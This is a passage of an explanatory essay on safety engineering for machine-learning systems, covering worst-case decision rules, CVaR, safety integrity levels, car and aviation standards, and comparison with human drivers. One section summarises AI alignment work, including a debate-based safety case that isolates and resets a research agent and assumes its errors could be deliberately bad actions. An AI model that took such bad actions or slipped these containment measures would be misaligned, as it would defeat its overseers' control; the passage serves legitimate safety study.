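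Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, gathered 24 principles and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh apply these categories to machine learning.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when airship builders avoid hydrogen. For a learned model, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend rules that people can read and inputs that cause the outcome, not ones that are merely correlated with it. Varshney helped build a model at IBM that predicted which employees would resign. Because its rules were readable, the team saw that some predictions depended on contracts that kept staff from an acquired company at IBM for a fixed period. That pattern would not last, and a less readable model could have kept using it without the team noticing. Restricting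 a model in this way may lower its measured accuracy, a loss the two engineers accept.

Safety reserves in machine learning are margins that allow for a model being wrong about the world. A safe-fail mechanism, such as a fuse, leaves a system harmless when the system stops working. The reject option, which lets a model decline to decide, does this if a person has time to take over, but a system that must respond within milliseconds needs something like a train's dead man's handle. Procedural safeguards include audits, training, and software that warns inexperienced users before they set up a model badly. Varshney and Alemzadeh also count simulated failures as procedural safeguards, such as testing a surgical robot with noisy sensors or a novice's mistaken commands.

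### Where the extra caution applies

Varshney and Alemzadeh ask for these measures only for outcomes above their harm threshold. For those outcomes, designers must reduce epistemic uncertainty as well as risk, so a reactor controller needs a different objective from a Go program, not just different numbers in the same formula.

They add that applications where errors can do serious harm also tend to be more uncertain. Varshney had earlier divided machine learning into Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, and Type B applications, such as choosing the top story on a news site. A news site can train on billions of examples and measure average performance over millions of clicks. A diagnostic model may be used on only a handful of patients, who may differ from those in its training data. Varshney concedes that there is no prior reason for applications with more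 serious harms to be more uncertain.

Driving fits the pattern only loosely, because its errors can be severe but it supplies a great deal of data. Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss a fatal crash in which a car on autopilot failed to brake for a white truck under a bright sky. They describe it as the first known death in more than 130 million miles. Those miles on ordinary roads had taught the system little about that scene. The uncertainty depends more on the particular situation than on the application, so a designer who sorts by application will miss it.

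The same weakness affects their exclusion of advertising and recommendation systems. They consider someone who sees an advertisement for a worse-paid job and ends up with a poorer life, but set this harm aside as too delayed and hypothetical to count as a safety issue. They also argue that these systems have so much data that uncertainty is a minor concern. But the data are mostly about clicks, so a company can measure very precisely how often people click on a video without knowing anything about how it affects them afterwards.

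Suppose a service makes a billion recommendations a day, and one in 100 million contributes to a serious injury, perhaps by showing self-harm to a depressed teenager. The service would then contribute to ten serious injuries a day. A trial of ten million recommendations would probably include no such case, and because the trial counts clicks, it would not record the injury if one occurred. Varshney and Alemzadeh themselves expected the European Union's 2018 data-protection rules to restrict recommendation systems, along with credit and insurance scoring. Their threshold is more useful when designers apply it to each outcome a system could produce, whatever the product.

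### Between the average and the worst case

Two methods give bad outcomes extra weight without adopting full maximin. Robust optimisation suits a designer who doubts the probabilities, while conditional value at risk (CVaR) suits one who accepts them but wants severe losses to count for more than they would in an average.

Robust optimisation starts with a set of possible models of the world, written θ. Within each model the designer calculates an ordinary average loss, R(h, θ), for each policy h. The designer then chooses the policy whose average is least bad under the least favourable model. Suppose engineers do not know whether a reactor vessel is sound or corroding, and expect these monthly losses:

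| Policy | Vessel sound | Vessel corroding |
|---|---|---|
| Full rate | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Reduced rate | $60,000 | $100,000 |

The robust choice is the reduced rate, because its worst average cost is $100,000, compared with $500,000 for the full rate. If the vessel is sound, the reduced rate costs an extra $50,000 a month. Minimising expected cost would mean choosing the full rate unless the chance of corrosion were above one in nine. The robust method is attractive because it doesn't require an estimate of that chance.

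Varshney prefers to compare each policy's loss, R(h, θ), with that of the best available policy under the same model, R*(θ). A designer can minimise either the largest difference, R(h, θ) − R*(θ), which is like a safety margin, or the largest ratio, R(h, θ) / R*(θ), which is like a safety factor. In the example, running at full rate could cost $400,000 more than the best policy and running at the reduced rate only $50,000 more, so a designer minimising the difference would choose the reduced rate. A designer minimising the ratio would choose full rate, because it costs at most five times as much as the best policy, while the reduced rate could cost six times as much. The ratio is misleading here because it ranks a sixfold increase in a small loss as worse than a fivefold increase in a large one. Where losses can include deaths, the difference is the safer measure.

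CVaR uses a single set of probabilities. It is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases, α, and designers can calculate it as the smallest value, over all cut-offs t, of

t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α,

where E means the average over all cases. Compare two policies. Policy A loses 1 unit in 10% of cases, and policy B loses 100 units in 0.1% of cases. Both lose 0.1 on average. In the worst 1% of cases, A always loses 1, so its CVaR is 1. B loses 100 in a tenth of those cases and nothing in the rest, so its CVaR is 10. (In the formula, the best cut-off is 1 for A and 0 for B.)

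| Cases averaged | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 | 100 |
| Single worst | 1 | 100 |

How CVaR ranks policies depends on α, the share of worst cases it averages over. At α = 10% it cannot separate A from B, and at α = 0.1% it gives the same answer as maximin. CVaR can also favour a policy with a much higher average loss. A third policy that loses 9 units every time has a CVaR of 9, so at α = 1% it beats B, although its average loss is 90 times higher. Designers can limit this effect by minimising a weighted sum of the average loss and the CVaR. With weights of 0.9 on the average and 0.1 on the CVaR, A scores 0.19, B scores 1.09 and the third policy scores 9, so A ranks first and B second.

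CVaR does not correct for wrong probabilities. If engineers test policy B on 1,000 cases, they have a 37% chance of seeing no loss, and B will then look better than A on every measure in the table. The worst 1% of 1,000 cases is only ten cases, so CVaR estimates rest on very little data where accuracy matters most. A designer worried about both severe losses and wrong probabilities can combine the methods by choosing the policy with the lowest CVaR under the least favourable model, but this reduces average performance further.

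### Decisions that developers can correct

Whether policy B is worse than policy A depends partly on how many decisions are made. Over 1,000 decisions, each policy loses 100 units on average, but B's total may easily be 0 or 200. Over a million decisions, B's total typically varies by only about 3%. The difference between the policies then nearly disappears if the losses are money and the owner can survive them, but if each large loss is a death, a steadier total does not help the people who die.

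*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) applies a similar distinction to the problem of making AI systems do what their developers want. A situation is low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions. Only the average over a long period matters, and developers can collect new data and retrain the system well within that period. When conditions change, the system performs badly until developers retrain it on the new cases. They don't have to foresee the difficult cases, because mishandling each one at first does little harm.

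His formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take account of a mistake, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is for the system to fall short of an ideal one by no more than an amount proportional to

ρ × k × √T.

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the permitted loss per decision shrinks over time. With ρ at $10 and k at 100, and leaving out the constant of proportionality, the permitted total loss is $1 million after a million decisions, or $1 each, and $10 million after 100 million decisions, or 10 cents each. If one decision can kill, ρ is at least $14.2 million, using the US figure for a death. The permitted total after a million decisions is then equivalent to 100,000 deaths, which makes the guarantee useless. Its proof also requires convexity, a mathematical property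 that neural networks lack, though Christiano gives informal reasons to expect similar behaviour from them.

Playing Go is low-stakes in this sense, and so is running a reactor if the worst the program can do is spoil a batch. Driving a car is not, even though the maker can correct the software after a crash. Christiano warns that low-stakes systems can still be dangerous. If people cannot understand what AI systems are doing, things can get worse over thousands of steps, each too small to matter. Recommendation systems could do harm in this way.

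Designers can sometimes turn a high-stakes setting into a low-stakes one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a company might make for using an AI agent in its own research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Other safeguards limit errors during the run. The developers keep retraining the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct and a simulated human judge decides.

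The argument allows the agent some rate of error. Because nobody can tell what the remaining errors would do, Buhl and colleagues assume that each has the worst possible consequence, and then ask whether the agent could still cause an unacceptable outcome. They use Z for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause such an outcome. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and one in 1,000 is bad, it will take about ten bad actions, so Z must be well above ten. For a car approaching a pedestrian, Z is 1. In high-stakes settings, they write, retraining is no longer enough, and developers would need assurance that the model's good behaviour isn't limited to training. They don't claim that anyone can yet make the argument convincingly, even for the low-stakes case.

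At a plant, the relief valve and the independent shutdown system serve the same purpose. Designing to the worst outcome is most persuasive in this form, because it makes that outcome milder while the system can keep working.

### Paralysis, and which cases to count

Critics reply that a designer can always imagine a worse outcome. In the corrosion example, closing the plant might lose $200,000 a month under every model, making it a worse choice than running at the reduced rate. But if someone adds a third model in which the vessel cracks even at the reduced rate, for an average loss of $1 million a month, closing the plant becomes the robust choice, however far-fetched the new model is. Closing the plant could also lead to disaster, and once the designer includes remote disasters for both options, the rule may favour neither.

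The usual answer is to limit which cases count. According to *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024), philosophers increasingly defend a precautionary principle limited to possible catastrophes, and Stephen Gardiner's version draws on Rawls. Hopster, a philosopher at the University of Twente, adds that an imagined catastrophe must reach a minimum level of plausibility before it justifies any precaution. Other writers have called this an "anti-paranoia requirement" or restricted the principle to "realistic outcomes".

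Applying a plausibility limit requires some estimate of probability, but the designer needs to know only whether a disaster is likely enough to consider, not whether its chance is one in 10,000 or one in 20,000. A numerical cut-off is easy to get around, though. An analyst who ignores every scenario rarer than one in a million a year could divide a single danger into 1,000 scenarios of one in ten million each, and so ignore a total chance of one in 10,000 a year. To prevent this, the analyst has to group scenarios by the harm they lead to before applying the limit.

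Engineers can instead describe the cases a system must handle in physical terms. Suppose a driverless car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 21 metres from 50 km/h. If its designers assume that a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, the car can pass the van at 30 km/h. If they assume that someone may step out 1 metre ahead, it can't exceed about 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace, which is too slow to be useful. Choosing 10 metres keeps the car usable, but the designers are accepting some chance of hitting people, who do sometimes step out closer than that. They can defend the figure only by saying how often people do so.

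*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single decision rule could settle such choices. Using examples from navigation, it describes precaution as a set of varied practices that cannot be ranked on one scale from weak to strong. This account fits engineering better than maximin does. Designers add lifeboats to ships, extra strength to bridges and relief valves to industrial plants, but the worst case alone does not determine how much protection they add.

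## The case for severity classes and required safety levels

Standards bodies decide how much protection is enough by sorting hazards into a few classes. Engineers judge how bad a hazard's outcome could credibly be, then look up how often the protection may fail and how carefully its makers must build it. This is the method of functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with systems that must work correctly to keep people safe. It shares something with both views already described. More severe outcomes require stronger protection, as they do for designers who plan for the worst, but each class allows a small chance of failure, which maximin never does.

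The main argument for classes is that engineers need little knowledge to use them. Most classes span a factor of ten or more, so engineers need to distinguish a one-in-100 failure from a one-in-10,000 failure, but not one in 10,000 from one in 12,000. Classes also let companies divide the work, because a firm can build a shutdown system to a stated level without studying every plant that will use it. Finally, they address design mistakes, for which nobody has a failure rate, by requiring more rigorous development for more dangerous functions.

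### Safety integrity levels at a plant

IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each applies to a safety function, such as closing a feed valve when the pressure gets too high. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *iec 61508 development* define safety integrity as the probability that the function performs as required, under all stated conditions and within a stated time. If the function is needed once a year or less, the level limits the probability that it fails when needed, called the probability of failure on demand. If the function is needed more often or continuously, the level limits its dangerous failures per hour.

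| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in a reactor would exceed its safe limit 0.1 times a year, and operators catch nine in ten cases. That leaves 0.01 a year. If each remaining case would kill someone, and the company tolerates a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year for such a death, the shutdown function may fail with a probability of at most

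2 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.01 = 0.002,

or 2 times in 1,000, which is SIL 2. If the overpressure would only spoil a batch, and the company tolerates that 0.01 times a year, it needs no further protection. The vessel, the operators and the control program are the same in both cases. Only the severity differs.

The answer also depends heavily on the other figures. If operators catch only half the cases, 0.05 cases a year remain, the permitted probability drops to 0.0004, and the function needs SIL 3. It also needs SIL 3 if the company installs a learned controller that lets the pressure climb once a year instead of once in ten years, even though the controller is not part of the shutdown function. If someone is within lethal range only a tenth of the time, SIL 1 is enough.

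Weighing by expected cost would lead to much the same design here. At the US value of $14.2 million for a death, the unprotected hazard has an expected cost of $142,000 a year, and a shutdown function that fails 2 times in 1,000 cuts that to $284. A function ten times more dependable would save only another $256 a year. The two methods lead to different designs when the tolerable frequency is stricter than costs alone would justify. If it were 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, the company would have to buy SIL 3 whatever the price. In Britain, the company may have to reduce the risk below its own target if a further reduction is reasonably practicable.

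The probabilities in the table apply only to random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out, according to the software company itemis's glossary. A mistake in the specification or the software is a systematic fault, which causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances arise. IEC 61508 therefore also sets development requirements for each level, and a function must meet both these and the probability target.

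### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

ISO 26262 has four levels for road vehicles, A to D, with D the most demanding. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management (QM). ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard that covers hazard analysis, is still current, although ISO has marked it for revision.

Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). S1 means light or moderate injuries. S2 means severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, and S3 means injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive. C3 means that the people involved would find the situation difficult or impossible to control. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US road-safety regulator, reproduce the standard's tables. These are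 the levels for S3:

| Exposure | C1, simply controllable | C2, normally controllable | C3, difficult or uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2, low | QM | A | B |
| E3, medium | A | B | C |
| E4, high | B | C | D |

Every entry is one level lower for S2 than for S3, and two levels lower for S1. The table is therefore equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and lower totals give QM. If each step represents roughly a tenfold change, adding the numbers is the same as multiplying severity by probability, so the car industry's classes are a coarse way of weighing outcomes by expected harm.

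Becker and colleagues rated five hazards of a generic lane-keeping system in 48 driving situations. In one, the car travels at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, the system steers too little, and the car leaves the road and hits something rigid. The crash could kill (S3), cars spend more than 10% of their time in such conditions (E4), and an inattentive driver could not recover (C3), so the hazard gets level D. If the driver were attentive and could normally recover, it would get level C. The researchers rated inattentive drivers separately because of evidence on reaction times. One study they cite found that a distracted driver takes about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning, and others suggest that the driver's attention takes about 10 seconds to return to the road.

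In cars, a hazard keeps the highest level it receives in any situation, which is a worst-case rule inside a method that otherwise weighs probabilities. But the level measures risk more than severity, so a hazard that can kill may still end up at level A or QM if it is rare or easy to control. Becker and colleagues point out that a low level doesn't mean the hazard is any less severe.

### Failure limits in civil aviation

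Aviation links severity to probability more directly. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, sets out five severity classes.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
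| Major | Much smaller margins, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries outside the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

Regulators limit the probability of each type of catastrophic aircraft failure to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would suffer a given failure about once in 333 years. Regulators based the limit on a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one failure per billion hours.

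These limits are also similar to those that an expected-cost calculation would give. At $14.2 million a death, they allow an expected cost of up to $1.42 per flight hour for a hazardous failure that kills one person, and up to $2.13 for a catastrophic one that kills 150. The match is poor at the edge of a class. A failure that kills two people has the same limit of 10⁻⁹ as one that kills 150, so its permitted expected cost is less than 3 cents per flight hour.

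Designers must also assume that any single component can fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and must show that no such failure would be catastrophic. This rule still protects passengers if somebody has calculated a failure's probability wrongly. The FAA allows exceptions only in narrow cases, such as a failure so physically implausible that nobody expects it to happen. It treats the numerical limits on probability as guidelines, and a calculation that meets them is "not necessarily sufficient" evidence of a safe design.

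The FAA also drops numerical probability limits where nobody can estimate the probabilities. It exempts much emergency cabin equipment from these limits because so many different events can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. For certain single brake failures, it limits the harm by requiring that the failure no more than double the braked stopping distance. Regulators could likewise limit what a learned component can do when its failure rate is unknown.

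Systems such as passenger entertainment are at the other end of the scale. A chess program on a seat-back screen may crash as often as its owner will tolerate, and it doesn't have to play well. But the screen must not start a fire, give anyone an electric shock or disturb the aircraft's other systems, so its makers have to isolate it from dangerous equipment.

### How the class affects the fallback

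At a plant with a safe state, a high severity class usually leads to a fail-safe design. The University of Edinburgh slides describe the typical IEC 61508 function as one that moves the system into a safe state when a demand triggers it. For example, engineers can use compressed air to hold a feed valve open against a spring, so that the valve closes if the air supply is lost. A higher SIL makes the valve more likely to close when it must. At this plant, an unnecessary closure, called a spurious trip, reduces production but injures nobody.

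In a car's emergency braking system, neither failing to brake nor braking without cause is harmless. Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI* that braking at the wrong moment can itself cause severe harm. Engineers therefore have to rate the two errors as separate hazards, each with its own safety level, and making the system readier to brake reduces the first hazard but increases the second. Rueß and Burton suggest defining a set of safe states and proving that braking always keeps the car within it. The proof is useful only if the set accounts for the relevant dangers. If the designers left out a lorry following close behind, for example, the car could be hit even though the proof holds.

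When stopping a function is itself hazardous, the severity class applies to keeping that function running. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a car that loses its steering at motorway speed may leave the road before it can brake to a stop. A fail-degraded design might give the car a second, weaker steering motor that can take it to the shoulder at reduced speed. A fail-operational design would let it finish the trip on redundant parts. The fail-degraded design costs less and is enough if the car can always reach a safe place, so the choice depends on how long the car must keep driving after a fault as well as on the severity of losing control.

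Industries use "fail-safe" differently, which causes some confusion. The FAA's "fail-safe design concept" includes backup systems that keep an aircraft flying after an engine or hydraulic system fails, which a car engineer would call fail-operational.

Redundancy works best when the parts fail independently. Suppose each of two steering computers fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million. If one failure in 100 disables both computers, perhaps because they share a power supply, the chance is about one in a million, or 100 times higher. ISO 26262 lets manufacturers meet a higher safety level with two parts built to a lower one, as long as the parts are sufficiently independent. For example, two headlights built to level A can together meet level B.

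Two copies of one learned model do not meet this condition at all, because both will miss the same pedestrian when given the same image. The second copy protects the car if a chip breaks, but protecting it against the model's mistakes requires a system that fails in different situations, such as a radar with conventional software.

### Rating a driverless car's own fallback

Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on rating controllability for vehicles that drive themselves without human backup. Some designs have no steering wheel or pedals, and no rule obliges manufacturers to fit another system that could take over. The researchers therefore gave all such vehicles the worst rating, C3.

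That is cautious, but it makes the rating useless for comparing designs. With C3 throughout, every common hazard that could kill gets level D, whether the car can pull onto the shoulder or has no fallback at all. Shinde and colleagues, three of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, would separate such designs by rating the vehicle's own fallback. They call this rating transferability and define four classes:

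- T0: a seamless transfer to fully redundant parts;
- T1: a reliable fallback with reduced function, such as pulling onto the shoulder;
- T2: a fallback that works only in some conditions, and may amount to stopping in the lane;
- T3: no fallback that works in time.

Engineers would inject faults and measure how often the vehicle reaches a safe stopping place within the time allowed. The rating must use the lower end of the confidence interval for that success rate, so a few successful tests aren't enough for a high class. Each rating applies only to a stated type of fault in stated driving conditions. A truck might be rated T1 for a camera failure on a dry motorway and T3 for the same failure in a tunnel.

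Shinde and colleagues add a second rating, P0 to P3, for how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. It takes the worst of four measures, which cover how normal the vehicle's path is, how clear its intention is, whether its signals match its movements, and whether it brakes or swerves for no visible reason. They combine the two ratings into a new controllability class,

C = min(3, T + penalty),

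where the penalty is 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A truck that reliably reaches the shoulder (T1) but whose movements often confuse cyclists (P2) gets C2, which would point to level C for a common hazard that can kill. If it can only stop in its lane (T2), it gets C3 and level D.

The proposal risks being circular. A dependable fallback would earn a better controllability rating, which would lower the safety level, and that level decides how dependable the fallback has to be. Shinde and colleagues try to prevent this by forbidding manufacturers to count the same fallback both in the rating and as the measure that satisfies the resulting level. They also present their rating as extra evidence that leaves the official level unchanged. The classes have no agreed success rates yet, and the penalty formula is only a convention. Under one alternative they list, which takes the worse of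 the two ratings, the truck that can only stop in its lane would be rated C2 instead of C3. For now, the proposal's main use is to make manufacturers record the conditions in which a fallback works.

### Why learned components fit badly

According to Rueß and Burton, safety engineers have traditionally relied on four conditions: a responsible person to fall back on, behaviour regular enough to test, well-defined operating conditions, and a complete specification before the system goes into use. Learned components weaken all four. For example, emergency braking has to act faster than any driver could, so the driver cannot serve as the fallback. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train a model on examples instead.

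*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) reports on a workshop held by ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. Functional safety standards have tables of the techniques programmers should use at each stage of development, depending on the safety integrity level (SIL). Those stages don't match the way developers collect data and train a model. Adler and Klaes see two obstacles to writing new tables for learned models. First, no standard quantifies how much a software technique reduces failures, so nobody can show that a check on training data is as effective as a code review. Second, common classifiers are wrong between one time in 10 and one time in 1,000, while SIL 4 permits between one failure in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

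The second obstacle is less serious than it seems for the lower levels. The plant's shutdown function is allowed to fail 2 times in 1,000, so a classifier that is wrong once in 1,000 would meet the limit if it were as accurate during a rare overpressure, when the function has to work. But that error rate comes from ordinary test data, and sensor readings during an overpressure may be unlike anything in the training set.

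Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how a learned model can have a failure probability at all. Once training is over, a fixed model always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are systematic, like those of other software. The inputs, however, arrive with some probability. If Pr(x) is the chance of meeting input x, and w(x) is 1 when the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 when it is right, then

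P(failure) = the sum of w(x) × Pr(x) over all possible inputs.

The failure probability therefore depends on both the model and its surroundings. If an airport has more fog in winter, the probability can rise even though the model is the same.

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, applies this to a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign. Missing a sign is a minor failure, because the pilots are also looking, so aviation guidance permits about one such failure per 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, which traces how component failures combine, puts the learned detector's share of this limit at 4 failures per 10,000 flights. With two signs on an average flight, the detector is allowed to miss about one sign in 5,000. It gets 12 images of each sign and needs a set number of detections to confirm that the sign is there.

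Suppose the detector misses the sign in one image in ten and must detect it in at least six of 12 images to confirm it. If the misses are independent, the detector fails to confirm about one sign in 20,000, which is well within the limit. But the 12 images show the same sign in the same light. In the extreme case, where glare spoils either all of them or none, the detector fails to confirm one sign in ten, or 500 times the permitted rate. The per-image accuracy is the same in both cases, so a developer who reports only that figure has not shown that the system meets its class.

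Aviation has so far avoided this problem by setting numerical targets only for hardware. Software gets a development assurance level, which requires more rigorous checking as severity rises but doesn't set a failure rate. Pai expects regulators to require both a numerical target and an assurance level for learned components.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions but excludes the nominal performance of a vehicle's electronics. It therefore does not apply when a camera system works as designed but mistakes a white lorry for sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind. It directs manufacturers to look for conditions that trigger them, to improve the design or restrict its use, and to search for dangerous situations that nobody has yet thought of.

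ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. While it was still in development, Adler and Klaes wrote that its scope included the evidence a manufacturer needs to argue that the whole system is safe. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard.

For other industries, ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in 2024, a technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no known methods are enough. It also grades how a system uses AI, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no influence on one. Between these extremes is AI that sits outside the safety function but can place more demands on it, such as the learned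 plant controller that raised the required level from SIL 2 to SIL 3. ISO and IEC have since worked on a successor, TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements.

None of these documents provides a recognised way to show that a learned component meets a given failure rate, as the SIL tables do for hardware. Developers mostly have to argue their case instead. That is reasonable while the evidence is limited, but it loses some of the simplicity that made classes attractive.

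The European Union's AI Act puts a similar idea into law. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of certain regulated products or serves one of a list of purposes that includes running critical infrastructure, hiring staff and scoring credit. A program that only plays chess is not high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, including, where appropriate, a way to halt the system in a safe state. The Act sets no permitted failure rate. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

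### Criticism of matrices and levels

Many companies assign classes with a risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood. The risk analyst Tony Cox argues in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a matrix groups losses of $1 million to $10 million together and divides frequencies at 0.1 a year. A hazard that costs $9 million and occurs 0.09 times a year has an expected loss of $810,000 a year, while one that costs $1.1 million and occurs 0.11 times a year has an expected loss of $121,000. The matrix ranks the second hazard higher because it falls in the higher frequency band.

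Cox also shows that a matrix can do worse than chance when more severe outcomes are less likely, as they usually are. Suppose loss c and probability p are each measured from 0 to 1, and every hazard satisfies p = 0.75 − c. A simple matrix splits both scales at 0.5, rating a hazard "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above. A hazard with c = 0.4 and p = 0.35 is rated "low" and has an expected loss of 0.14, while one with c = 0.1 and p = 0.65 is rated "medium" and has an expected loss of 0.065. Every "low" hazard in this example has a larger expected loss than every "medium" one, so a company that dealt with the "medium" hazards first would be addressing the smaller expected losses first.

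Defenders can reply that good schemes use bands that grow by a constant factor, such as ten, which limits the error. Engineers can also avoid the grid, as in the reactor example, by estimating frequencies and calculating the permitted failure probability directly. Neither reply justifies a badly drawn matrix, and even tenfold bands can put two hazards whose expected losses differ by a factor of nearly 100 in the same cell. That matters more when the estimates are good, but engineers who can't estimate a frequency to within a factor of 100 lose little by using broad bands. All these methods fail if someone puts the hazard in the wrong severity class, as happened with a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX.

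In *Understanding the Use, Misuse, and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000), the safety consultant Felix Redmill criticises a different weakness of SILs. Standards define them in different ways, so a level from one industry may not mean the same in another. A supplier may advertise a "SIL 3" component, although a level properly belongs to a safety function in a particular system. Developers may also claim that a system has reached SIL 3 because they followed the SIL 3 process, but this shows only that they took care, not how often the system fails. A neural network with a SIL certificate would invite both mistakes. The usual defence of SILs is that nobody has a better measure for software, which is also why aviation's guidelines deliberately avoid giving software a failure probability.

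Adler and Klaes would replace the tables with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with its evidence and assumptions set out for others to check. If an infrared camera detects workers near a robot, for instance, the argument has to include the assumption that the camera can sense their body heat through whatever they are wearing. With a table of approved techniques, that assumption might go unnoticed. Once it is written down, the operator can restrict clothing and keep measuring after installation whether the assumption holds.

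Participants in the ExamAI workshop raised several objections. Two auditors may reach different verdicts on the same argument, and Adler and Klaes cite research that found no justification for relying on any existing technique for quantifying confidence in such arguments. Suppliers may refuse to reveal how their components work. Few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to judge the result, and a checklist is often quicker and cheaper.

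Assurance cases and classes are easier to combine than this dispute suggests. For a learned model, Adler and Klaes want developers to show first that conventional software could hardly do the job, and then that other parts of the system limit the harm from the model's errors. Finally, developers must show that the probability of dangerous errors is as low as reasonably practicable and meets a numerical target. At a plant, that target can come from the same calculation that gave the shutdown function SIL 2.

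## The case for comparing an AI system with what it replaces

A safety level such as SIL 2 sets the same limit whether new equipment replaces something safe or something dangerous. People who favour comparison begin with whatever does the job now, such as a human driver or an older controller, and ask whether the AI system would do less harm over the same amount of work. If R is the expected harm, they accept the system when

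R(new) < R(old).

The argument is strongest on the roads, where more than 37,000 people died in the United States in 2016. If a regulator keeps a safer car off the market until it is nearly perfect, people it would have saved die in ordinary crashes. Those deaths are easy to overlook, because nobody can say which victims would have lived. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the US association of state road-safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the crash record of human drivers.

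If people cause h units of harm per mile and the system causes a, then keeping the system from driving M miles costs

M × (h − a).

This loss arises when a regulator postpones a launch or a company suspends its fleet after an accident. It can also arise when an unsure car hands control to a person, but then h and a must be the values for that moment. A driver who hasn't been watching the road may be more dangerous in the next few seconds than the unsure car.

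### RAND's forecast of the cost of waiting

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a tool for projecting road deaths under different policies for introducing driverless cars. The projections depend on assumptions about how fast buyers replace their cars, how fast driverless cars improve, how much people travel and whether ordinary cars become safer too. For *The Enemy of Good*, published the same year by RAND, a US research institute, Kalra and Groves ran the model with 500 combinations of these assumptions. In each, they compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the finding that the earlier launch saved more lives in the short term in nearly all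 conditions, and in the long term in all of them.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios.

| | Launch when 10% safer | Launch when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| About 90% safer than people | By 2035 | At launch |
| 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

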